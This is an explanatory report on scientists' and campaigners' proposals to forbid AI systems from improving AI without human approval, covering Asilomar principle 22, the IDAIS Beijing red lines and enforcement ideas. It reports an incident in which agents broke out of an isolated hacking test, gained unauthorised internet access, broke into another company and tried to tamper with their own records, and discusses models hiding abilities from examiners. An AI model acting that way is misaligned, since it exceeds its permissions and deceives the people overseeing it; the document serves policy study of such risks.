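# Bans on AI Systems Improving AI: Scientists' Statements and Campaign Red Lines

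## What it means for AI to improve AI, and why some want it forbidden

AI companies use their existing systems to help build more capable ones. Since 2024, groups of scientists and campaigners have proposed that AI systems should not improve themselves, or build better AI, without human permission. The proposals include public statements, campaign plans, bills and draft treaties, and differ in what they forbid.

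The practice they address is already routine. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of making AI systems better by writing code, designing and running experiments, preparing data, and training and testing models. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this work between two kinds of staff. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep the experiments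 running, fix bugs and assemble the data.

Building an AI model starts with code. Engineers need software that spreads the training over thousands of chips, and low-level routines that control how each chip does its arithmetic. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) lists both among the parts of the job that AI agents now speed up or automate, along with scaffolding, the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

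Developers also need data, including text from the internet, demonstrations by experts, and practice tasks with automatic scoring, which they call training environments. AI models filter the text and grade the answers. At the workshop Toner and colleagues describe, one company employee said he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself.

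In the training run, computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs score better. A run can take three months or more, and an existing AI system can monitor it and fix problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. The company's model Claude traced the fault to a single debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken two to three days of work. Developers can also keep improving a finished model through shorter rounds of training, so a rule that covers only large training runs would miss some of the improvement.

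In the last step of the cycle, developers test what the new model can do and whether it misbehaves, and the results shape the next round of experiments. AI systems grade much of this testing too. People have held on longest to the choice of what to try next. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still fell well short of them in choosing goals.

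### Four degrees of automation

For a prohibition, how much of the work an AI system takes over matters more than the stage at which it works. At the lowest degree, the system is a tool, and a person decides on every change. An engineer, for example, asks for a few lines of code, reads them and copies them into the program.

At the next degree, the system does whole tasks under supervision. A person supplies a goal, the system finds the method, and the person reviews the result. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern" of this kind. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

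A system that runs research projects also proposes hypotheses, designs experiments and interprets the results. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment and did much better than two human researchers had done in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

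At the highest degree, AI improves AI with no human involved. The AI system chooses the aims, builds and trains its successor, and judges whether the successor is good enough. The successor then repeats the process. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had not reached this point.

The degrees blend into one another. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 of them expected AI to move gradually from coding help to autonomous research. One professor predicted that once people became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means". Supervision can also weaken without anyone deciding that it should. For example, an engineer who approves a thousand machine-written changes a day is formally in charge of all of them but has probably understood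 few.

### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system helps make a more capable AI system, which then helps make the next. Each improved system is usually a new model, so the old one need not rewrite its own code. Companies disagree about how much of the work the AI must do for the term to apply. An Associated Press explainer, published in Fortune as *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), found that some leading companies count any feedback from AI on model improvement, while others count only full autonomy. The loop has not started under the narrower definition, but under the broader one it has run for years. As the computer scientist John Thickstun points out in the explainer, people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. A ban that uses the term without choosing between these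 definitions could outlaw the daily practice of every leading laboratory, or nothing that any of them yet does.

Evidence for the wide reading does not prove the narrow one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: that AI can assist research, that better AI assists it more effectively, and that the process can become autonomous enough to sustain itself.

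The worry about such a loop predates the technology. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine able to surpass every human intellectual activity could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. The result, he wrote, would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

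Present-day authors use the term for a very rapid rise in AI capability that could follow if recursive self-improvement sped itself up. Chan and colleagues describe better AI systems acting as a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces still better systems. Whether this process speeds up or dies away depends on whether the workforce grows fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists express this balance as *r*, roughly the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. With research fully automated, progress fades if *r* is below 1, holds steady at exactly 1, and accelerates above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and there were no other obstacles, progress would become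 ten times faster within about a year and a half.

Those conditions may not hold. Experiments need computing power, training runs take months, and some tasks may be hard to automate and slow the rest. The estimates of *r* also rest on limited data. At a workshop held by Toner and colleagues, some participants expected rapid progress to very advanced systems and others expected an early plateau. Each group could explain away the evidence that the other found significant. Toner and colleagues concluded that it may be hard to detect or rule out an explosion in advance.

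### The reasoning for a ban

The argument for prohibition starts with speed. In the Fortune piece, Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, says that AI works much faster than people, so research speeds up as AI takes over more of it. Human review does not speed up at the same rate, and Anthropic reports that it has already become a bottleneck in the company's own work. A company in this position can slow its AI to the pace of its reviewers or accept changes that no person has followed, and competition pushes it towards the second option.

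Changes that nobody has followed can then build up. An AI system might pick up a goal in training that its developers did not intend and pass it on to the systems it helps to build. Each generation would be more capable than the last and less well understood. The evidence that goals could be passed on this way is indirect. Chan and colleagues point to an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which roughly 1,200 of its agents were supposed to complete hacking tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident is good evidence that agents can get around the limits of a test, but it does not show that a model can pass its goals to the next one, because these agents were not building a successor.

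Supporters of a ban set self-improvement apart from other dangerous abilities because it can let a system outgrow every other limit on it. Developers and regulators fit their limits to a particular system. For example, they test how much it could help someone make a biological weapon, then choose safeguards to match. If the system then makes itself more capable, those tests and safeguards were designed for a less capable version. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI has also made this argument. Supporters add that the rule has to be in place beforehand, because self-improvement might outpace ordinary lawmaking once it started.

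This argument depends heavily on the assumption that nobody tests the improved system before it is put to use. If a person must approve each new version, and new tests must come before the approval, the other limits can be renewed each time. This is the case for forbidding improvement "without human approval" instead of forbidding it outright, though the rule's value then depends on the quality of the approval.

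Not everyone who accepts the danger wants a ban. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers were split on whether red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured measures to make the companies' work more transparent. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, ask governments to monitor the automation and develop ways to control its pace, but do not ask for a general ban.

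### Red lines and safety standards

A red line is a limit on AI behaviour or use that nobody may ever cross. Supporters usually propose red lines for international agreement. A safety standard, by contrast, allows an activity if the developer meets certain conditions.

Companies have blurred the distinction between red lines and safety standards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rulebook, that used "red line" for capabilities too risky to have under the safeguards of the time. Anthropic committed to developing stronger safeguards for models with these capabilities. It did not promise never to build such models, so the policy's "red lines" were safety standards.

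In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council say that a red line should forbid behaviour that is clear, measurable and obviously unacceptable, and should apply everywhere. Self-improvement is hard to call obviously unacceptable, because an AI system that repairs a training script does no immediate harm. The danger lies in what a long series of such repairs might add up to. The council's nine examples include a ban on AI systems copying themselves but not one on AI systems improving themselves.

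People also disagree about how clearly a ban could be defined. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, groups copying and improving without human approval together, and suggests that both lend themselves to a technical definition because they involve identifiable actions and outcomes. This is persuasive for copying, which puts a second set of weights on another machine, but less so for improvement, which may consist of a better data filter or a faster piece of chip code.

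### Banning a capability or banning an activity

A law saying "no AI system may improve itself" would ban people or AI systems from an activity, whatever the systems were able to do. If the law instead said "no AI system may be able to improve itself," it would ban a capability, and a system that could improve itself would violate it even if it never did so.

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. They write that enforcement therefore begins only after harm has occurred. This approach suits self-improvement poorly, because the argument for a ban is that it may be too late to act by then. Self-improvement also takes place on a company's own computers, where outsiders see little of it.

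A capability is easier to check in advance than an activity, because a regulator can test a model before release. But the relevant abilities are very general. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, says that programming, mathematics, research, tool use and coherent work over long periods make recursive self-improvement plausible. Customers pay for the same abilities, so a strict capability ban might cover models already on sale. A developer would also have to train a new model before anyone could test whether it was lawful.

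The OECD site's essay takes a position between the two. It would require developers to design systems that cannot cross a red line even when instructed to, and to prove this before deployment. It also concedes that developers probably could not prove this for many current language models.

### What a drafter has to decide

Anyone who wants to turn the idea into a rule has to answer five questions.

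- What does the rule forbid? It could name a capability, an activity, or a result such as a jump in performance within a set time. The drafter also has to say whether small contributions, such as filtering data for the next model, count as improving AI.
- Whom does it bind? A court cannot fine an AI system, so the duty has to fall on a developer, its staff, the owner of a data centre or a state.
- What exception does it make? If human approval is enough, a person might approve each change, each experiment, each new model or a whole research programme in advance. The text may or may not require that this person understand what they approve.
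- Above what threshold does it apply? The measure could be computing power, a score on a test of research ability, or the share of the work that AI does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to develop oversight for such systems, says there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.
- Who checks, and what can they see? The inspectors might be company staff, private auditors, a national regulator or a rival government. Anthropic observes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

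## The 2017 Asilomar principle and the move from control to prohibition

In January 2017, researchers and company leaders at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on a principle that permitted self-improving AI under conditions. In March 2024, scientists meeting in Beijing declared that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, signed both texts.

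### How the conference agreed on its principles

The Future of Life Institute organised the Asilomar conference to find out whether people in the field shared a vision for AI. The speakers included Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, the three co-founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to the centre's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017).

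The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the list of principles was written. The organisers collected views from reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, then drafted a list based on where those views overlapped. They surveyed the attendees before the meeting and revised the draft heavily. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles, added several more and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. In a last survey, all the attendees said how far they supported each version. The final list has 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants.

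Agreement on that scale probably favoured wordings that sceptics could accept. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but was bothered by the one that warns against assuming upper limits on future AI. He thought it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon, and he was far more worried about lost jobs and terrorists. A principle that banned self-improvement outright might have lost the support of people like him, although the institute's account does not cover how principle 22, on self-improvement, was worded. The institute published researchers' comments on several principles, but none on that one.

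### Principle 22, clause by clause

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) require "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate in a manner that could ..." (principle 22).

The word "designed" makes the principle depend on the developer's intent. A company might build a general coding model for its customers and then use it to write the training software for the next model. The company has not obviously designed a system to improve itself, so the principle may not apply, even though this is how AI now contributes to AI research. To prove a breach, an inspector would need evidence of both the company's plans and what the system did.

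The principle covers two parallel dangers: self-improvement, which raises the quality of AI systems, and self-replication, which raises their number. The word "recursively" seems to exclude a single improvement, such as a system tuning its own settings once. The text does not specify whether building a separate, better model counts as self-improvement.

To meet the condition about speed, a rapid increase only has to be possible, so developers would need their safety measures in place before any intelligence explosion began. But the principle gives no rate or period for "rapidly", so two experts could disagree in good faith about whether a system qualified.

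Principle 22 is firmly worded. It is one of only three of the 23 principles that use "must", while most of the others use "should". But it doesn't specify which measures are required, who would enforce them or what the penalty would be. One developer could comply by setting up a review committee and another by cutting its computers off from the internet, and each could call its measures strict. A breach would be clear only if a developer had taken no measures at all.

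The participants were willing to reject some things altogether, such as an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which principle 18 states "should be avoided". No principle states this about self-improvement, or about superintelligence, which principle 23 allows people to develop for the benefit of all humanity. Principle 16 comes closest to requiring human approval, since it leaves people to choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", but they could delegate all AI research and still be following it.

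### From a duty to switch off to unnamed red lines

In October 2018 The Public Voice, a civil-society coalition, published its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* at an international conference of data protection officials in Brussels. The twelve guidelines deal mainly with people's rights when AI makes decisions about them and do not mention self-improvement. The last one, the termination obligation, requires an institution to shut down its AI system "if human control of the system is no longer possible".

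This duty is more definite than principle 22 because it names who has to act and what they have to do. But it applies only once the institution has lost control of the system, when it may no longer be able to switch it off. A self-improving system that remained under control would not trigger the duty. The explanatory memorandum from The Public Voice adds an earlier check, which requires institutions to assess a system before they deploy it. If they find substantial risks, the project "should not move forward".

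Under the termination obligation in the 2018 guidelines, an institution must turn off an AI system it can no longer control. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, goes further and cites the guidelines as the basis for a possible ban on developing AI systems that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of them.

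In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, went further and asked all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

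The letter does not mention self-improvement. It quotes Asilomar principle 20, which calls for advanced AI to be planned for with care, and says this is not happening. The pause would have slowed self-improvement only indirectly, because a company could still have used GPT-4 to write code, filter data or design experiments, as long as it did not train anything more powerful. The signatories even encouraged work to make existing systems more accurate. The letter's new requirement was that developers wait for safety rules before going further, whereas principle 22 lets them work on self-improving systems as long as they have controls.

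In October 2023, scientists from China, North America and Europe met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. Bengio convened it with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Their statement, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), recommends setting "clear red lines" and immediately terminating any AI system that crosses one, along with all its copies. Developers of the most advanced models would have to show regulators, during training and before deployment, that their systems would not cross the lines.

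The Oxford statement sets out a procedure but does not define the red lines or mention self-improvement. Its English and Chinese texts also differ on how binding the procedure is. The English text says developers "should" satisfy the regulators, which could be read as a recommendation, while the Chinese text describes a licence, requiring developers to prove their case before regulators give approval.

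The list came five months later, at the second dialogue in Beijing, and it included self-improvement. Eleven of the nineteen Oxford signatories signed again, according to the lists in IDAIS's own record of the dialogues, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

### What the change means in practice

Suppose a company wants an AI system to design and train its successor over a weekend. Under principle 22, the company may begin once it has strict safety measures, but it decides what counts as strict, and anyone who objects has to show that the measures are too weak. Under the Beijing rule, a person must approve before the system begins, so an inspector could establish a breach by finding no record of approval, however careful the company had been.

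The burden of proof also shifted to developers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing, calls on them to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the third dialogue, held in Venice in September 2024, repeated this demand and specified that developers should make the case to their own national authorities.

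The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor, as it is on whether self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion or a plateau. While that question is unresolved, the work can continue if objectors must prove it dangerous, but must stop if developers must prove it safe.

The two approaches can still have similar effects. A regulator could decide that "strict safety and control measures" means a licence for every new version, and principle 22 would then work much like a ban with an exception for approved projects. A ban would permit almost anything if managers signed approvals without reading them. The clearest difference is before anyone has written detailed rules, when principle 22 allows self-improvement under whatever controls the developer chooses, while the Beijing rule forbids it unless someone approves.

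Loose wording like that of principle 22 would do more damage in a ban than in a safety rule. A ban that covers too much stops ordinary engineering until someone approves it, rather than just making companies do some unnecessary work.

The Future of Life Institute made the same move on superintelligence. In 2017 it published a principle about the purposes for which people should develop superintelligence. In 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely. Its 2026 demands also cover recursive self-improvement.

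### The reasons that signatories gave

None of these later texts argues that principle 22 was mistaken. The Beijing statement refers in general terms to misuse and loss of control but gives no separate reason for its red line on self-improvement, and Bengio's published comments don't give one either. In 2017 he spoke about sharing wealth more equally so that fewer people would use AI maliciously or irresponsibly. At Oxford he asked developers to demonstrate safety before training and deploying their systems. After Beijing, according to the organisers' report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), he said the leading countries had to work together to avoid catastrophe.

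Russell (2023), another signatory, explained in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* why he wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. He pointed to the rules for aircraft, medicines and nuclear power, which require providers to show that a product is safe before selling it. Such rules usually rest on knowledge that does not yet exist for AI. Nobody can yet write a test that would exclude only the AI systems that threaten human existence, or say which earlier systems would lead to them. There is also no accepted design that engineers know to be reasonably safe, as there is for standard nuclear plants. Russell concluded that regulators should set basic requirements and leave providers to prove that they meet them. He told the senators "so be it" if a provider cannot do so.

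This is a good reason to make developers prove safety, but it is also a reason against any simple ban. If nobody can identify the systems that lead to danger, a ban on self-improvement may cover harmless work and miss some dangerous work. Russell acknowledged a related limit, that a system could meet his basic requirements and still do harm. His examples of unacceptable behaviour from the standpoint of technical safety were self-replication and breaking into other computers, and did not include self-improvement.

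The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, signed the Oxford statement but not the Beijing one. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) told US senators that regulators should grant no licence to develop "uncontrollable" AI until they were certain they could control it. By this he meant superintelligence, which he considered uncontrollable by definition. He argued that the ban would sacrifice few benefits, because existing kinds of AI could deliver nearly all those that people had so far imagined. This argument is weaker for a ban on self-improvement, since companies already use AI to improve those existing kinds. He also warned that an accident could set the whole industry back, as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island had done to American nuclear power.

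Geoffrey Hinton, who signed in Beijing, gave the most direct reason. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), an interview first broadcast that October, he said that AI systems might escape human control "by writing their own computer code to modify themselves". That explains why he might want self-modification on a list of red lines, although he did not ask for a ban on it there. He called for experiments to understand AI, government regulation, and a world treaty against military robots.

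## The 2024 Beijing statement: no AI able to improve itself without human approval

The red line on self-improvement comes from the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. On the first day the participants discussed the risks of AI and ways to regulate it, then agreed on a statement with five red lines. The other four cover power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception.

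### Who signed and whom they met

IDAIS lists 24 signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance. The Chinese signatories included the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. Zhang Peng, the head of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, also signed. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind signed, and the statement contains no pledge by any company.

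Hinton may not have attended the Beijing event in person. The organisers' report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, lists him among the scientists who worked on the proposals during the event. But according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety group, his trip to Shanghai in July 2025 appeared to be his first visit to China.

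On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.ai. The organisers report that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, but they do not name the officials or mention any commitment.

### What the red line forbids

Under the red line, no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...". In IDAIS's text, this covers exact copies and "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

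The words "able to" make the rule on self-improvement a ban on a capability. The scientists banned an activity when they addressed power seeking, writing that no AI system should "take actions" to increase its influence unduly. The organisers' report also treats the self-improvement rule as a ban on a capability, describing the statement as a call to prohibit the development of systems that can improve autonomously.

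What a system is able to do also depends on its surroundings. A model might know how to train a better version of itself but have no access to its own weights and no chips to train on. If "able to" refers only to skill, this model breaks the rule. If it also refers to means, the developer can comply by keeping the model away from the weights and chips. The exception for human approval fits the second reading better, because approving a project can give a model access but does not change what it knows. But on that reading, the same model could comply in one data centre and break the rule in another, and a developer who published the weights could no longer control the model's access to weights or chips.

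The phrase "copy or improve itself" covers two abilities, and copying is much easier to test. Within about a year of the Beijing meeting, two papers reported that AI systems could copy themselves: *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) and *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025).

The statement sets no minimum amount of improvement. A gain of one percentage point on one test counts, as does a new generation of models. Read literally, the rule even covers a shopping site's recommendation system that adjusts itself every night to the day's clicks. The scientists probably did not intend this. In remarks carried by Today in the Markets, Bengio spoke of red lines that "no powerful AI system should cross", but the red line itself does not include the word "powerful". A drafter would have to add and define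 it.

### Approval and assistance

The exception requires a person both to approve the improvement explicitly, so a developer could not treat silence as consent, and to assist with it. If managers signed an order allowing an AI system to design, train and test its successor over a weekend while nobody took part, they would have approved the project, but the system would be able to improve itself without their assistance, which the rule forbids. The assistance requirement therefore rules out fully automated AI research even at a company whose managers want it. The Global Call for AI Red Lines later proposed requiring only human authorisation, which would let the managers go ahead.

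The strictness of the condition depends on what counts as assistance. If paying for the electricity is enough, every AI system needs assistance and the condition excludes nothing. If a person has to contribute to the research, for example by choosing which experiments to run, the condition preserves a human role that companies are trying to automate. The statement does not define assistance or specify whose approval counts. The approver could be an engineer, a company's board, a regulator or a customer who has downloaded the model.

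The sentence about new systems fills a gap in the Asilomar principle, which left open whether building a separate, better model counted as self-improvement. The scientists in Beijing decided that it did. They compared the new system with the one that builds it, so a frontier model may build a small speech recogniser, which is weaker than itself, without anyone's approval. It is harder to tell whether the statement covers smaller contributions. A model that writes a better data filter has neither created a new AI system nor changed itself, but its developer's next model will be better as a result. Much of the work AI now does in AI research is of this kind.

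### How the red line on deception supports it

A ban on a capability depends on tests, which an AI system could defeat by performing worse than it can. Under the fifth red line, which addresses this problem, no AI system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines. A model that hid its research skills from examiners would break this rule even if it never tried to improve itself.

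The rule on deception also makes the exception for human approval safer. A person deciding whether to approve a successor relies on reports about what it can do, and the AI system that built it may have written those reports. If that system can reliably mislead the person, their approval is a weak safeguard.

The word "consistently" limits the rule to systems that can deceive repeatedly, so a single false answer in a test would not be a breach. This limit is sensible because language models make many false statements by accident. But a system good enough at deception to break the rule would also be good at passing the test for deception, and rewording the rule cannot remove this weakness. Regulators would need evidence that does not depend on the system's answers, such as logs of its actions or measurements of its internal workings.

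### The enforcement roadmap

As a first step in enforcing the red lines, the scientists wanted each country to immediately register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. With a register, a government would know which advanced systems existed within its borders and have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Their roadmap gives no figures for the thresholds. A developer can calculate a training run's compute before it begins, but can measure the model's capabilities only once training is under way.

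A regulator could learn from the registration of a large training run that a company is building a new model, but not whether people or AI systems designed it. To enforce this red line, the regulator would also need to know who did the research and who approved it.

National regulators would then adopt matching requirements. A country would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its regulations met the shared standards. Because the audit would examine regulations, a country with good laws but few inspectors might pass. The signatories expected the arrangement to prevent the development and deployment of forbidden systems "effectively", which seems too hopeful for self-improvement. Losing access to foreign markets would hurt a company that exports AI services but matter much less to a military laboratory or a company that kept its best model for its own research.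 The other large economies would also have to be willing to shut out a country as important as the United States or China.

The roadmap also includes multilateral institutions and agreements with their own enforcement mechanisms. The signatories did not name an existing body for the task or propose penalties other than loss of market access.

Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines, and the statement gives three examples of suitable evidence. The most familiar is rigorous testing. A test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because another prompt or better scaffolding might bring the ability out. The most direct way to test for self-improvement is to let a system try to build a better successor, so examiners would have to run a small, supervised version of the forbidden activity. The result might not hold for full-size models.

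A quantitative guarantee would show, for instance, that the chance of a breach under stated conditions is below one in a million. Engineers calculate such figures for aircraft parts from long records of failures, which don't exist for AI systems that improve themselves. A mathematical proof would give the most certainty, but it needs an exact definition of what it rules out. A developer might prove that a program cannot write to the file that holds its own weights. To prove that a model cannot contribute to any better model, the developer would first need a formal definition of "better".

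The scientists wanted these methods ready before there was "a meaningful risk" that a system would cross a red line. To keep up with progress, they recommended investment in automated model evaluation with human oversight, and they asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety. Automated evaluation is also one of the stages of AI research that a self-improving system would have to master. A drafter who adopted both the ban and this recommendation would have to explain why an AI system may evaluate its successor if it may not build it.

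### Models that can already program

The Beijing rule may already cover the coding models that companies sell, depending on how much of the work a model must do to count as "able to" improve itself.

If any useful contribution counts as self-improvement, the model breaks the rule, and so do most coding models on the market. If self-improvement means doing the whole job without people, from choosing the aim to judging the result, the model probably complies. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude still fell well short of skilled people in choosing goals. A system that needs a person for even one essential step cannot improve itself without assistance.

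The whole-job reading makes better sense of the text and does not restrict ordinary engineering, but it gives very little warning. A model that did nine-tenths of the work of AI research would be permitted, and the next version could do all of it without anyone at the company having decided to build a forbidden system. Tests would reveal this only after the system existed, and the Beijing statement does not specify what should happen to it then.

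In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, governments have little time left to develop the tests the Beijing scientists wanted.

A developer cannot easily comply by removing the skill, because customers pay for it. The practical alternative is to deny the model access to its weights, cap its computing power and require a person to approve any increase. The rule would then cover computer security instead of capability, which would make it easier to inspect, but it would fail whenever the security did. OpenAI agents got out of an isolated hacking test in 2026, which is a reason to doubt that isolation would hold against very capable systems.

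### What later dialogues did with the red line

The Beijing signatories promised to build on their list at later dialogues. The third dialogue, held in Venice in September 2024, focused on enforcing the list, according to the organisers' *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The new signatories included Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

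IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) refers to the Beijing red lines without repeating them. In its Safety Assurance Framework section, the scientists wrote that developers must show that their systems will not cross red lines "such as those" from Beijing. The rule on self-improvement therefore remained as an example of a red line, with its wording unchanged. The scientists also called for more scientific consensus on what the red lines should be.

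To make enforcement more precise, the scientists proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For models above them, states could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case before any further training or deployment. A safety case is a quantitative analysis meant to convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe.

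This helps with the problem of late warning. A regulator could set a threshold at the point where a model completes most steps of a small research project by itself, and stop further training until experts had reviewed the case for its safety. The framework is also one way to decide whose approval counts. But the experts would be approving an argument that a system is safe, rather than each improvement the system makes.

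The Venice scientists asked for stronger evidence than their Beijing statement had. The Beijing statement listed rigorous testing as one way for a developer to prove its case, but in Venice they wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained" understanding of a model and is not enough to guarantee the safety of advanced systems. They added audits by outsiders with access to a developer's staff, systems and records, monitoring after deployment, and automatic checks that would shut down a model operating outside its approved conditions. Access to records matters most for overseeing self-improvement, because it would let an auditor trace who designed a model and who authorised the work.

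The framework has a gap for models that a company uses only internally. The scientists' summary requires a safety case before a developer deploys a model, while other passages also cover development and further training. A company could argue that a model working in its own research department has not been deployed. A law based on the framework would need to cover internal use explicitly, since self-improvement would probably begin there.

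In July 2025 the fourth dialogue met in Shanghai and addressed deception. Its statement warned that some existing systems had shown the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". IDAIS's summary lists three requests: safety assurance from developers, "Global Verifiable Red Lines" with an international body to coordinate standards and verification, and research on systems that are safe by design. Neither this summary nor Concordia AI's account of the statement mentions self-improvement.

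The summary describes the new red lines as limits on "actions AI must never take". This is closer to a ban on an activity than the Beijing statement's "able to", which refers to capability. It avoids outlawing a model for its programming skill, but a regulator could no longer act before a system had done anything. The demand that the lines be verifiable is an advance on the Beijing rule, which gives inspectors no way to measure improvement.

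The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, dealt with attacks by people who misuse AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises its main warning: within a year, groups with minimal technical capacity would gain some of the cyberattack abilities that only states had possessed. The full text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), contains no red line on self-improvement. In the nearest passage, the signatories warn that AI agents can help build new specialised models for biology, which they treat as a risk of misuse. They mention loss of control over "increasingly autonomous AI systems" only near the end, among future dangers.

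The London signatories kept the Venice idea of thresholds and applied it to hacking. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of ability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and to write those levels into a legal compact. The scientists have not withdrawn the Beijing rule on self-improvement, but their most detailed proposals now concern other dangers.

### Reception in the West and in China

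Western coverage focused on the agreement between Chinese and Western scientists. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) quoted the rule on self-improvement and reported Ord's view that there had been "remarkable agreement" on the lines humanity must never cross. Ord had signed the statement, and those who agreed had accepted an invitation to discuss extreme risks.

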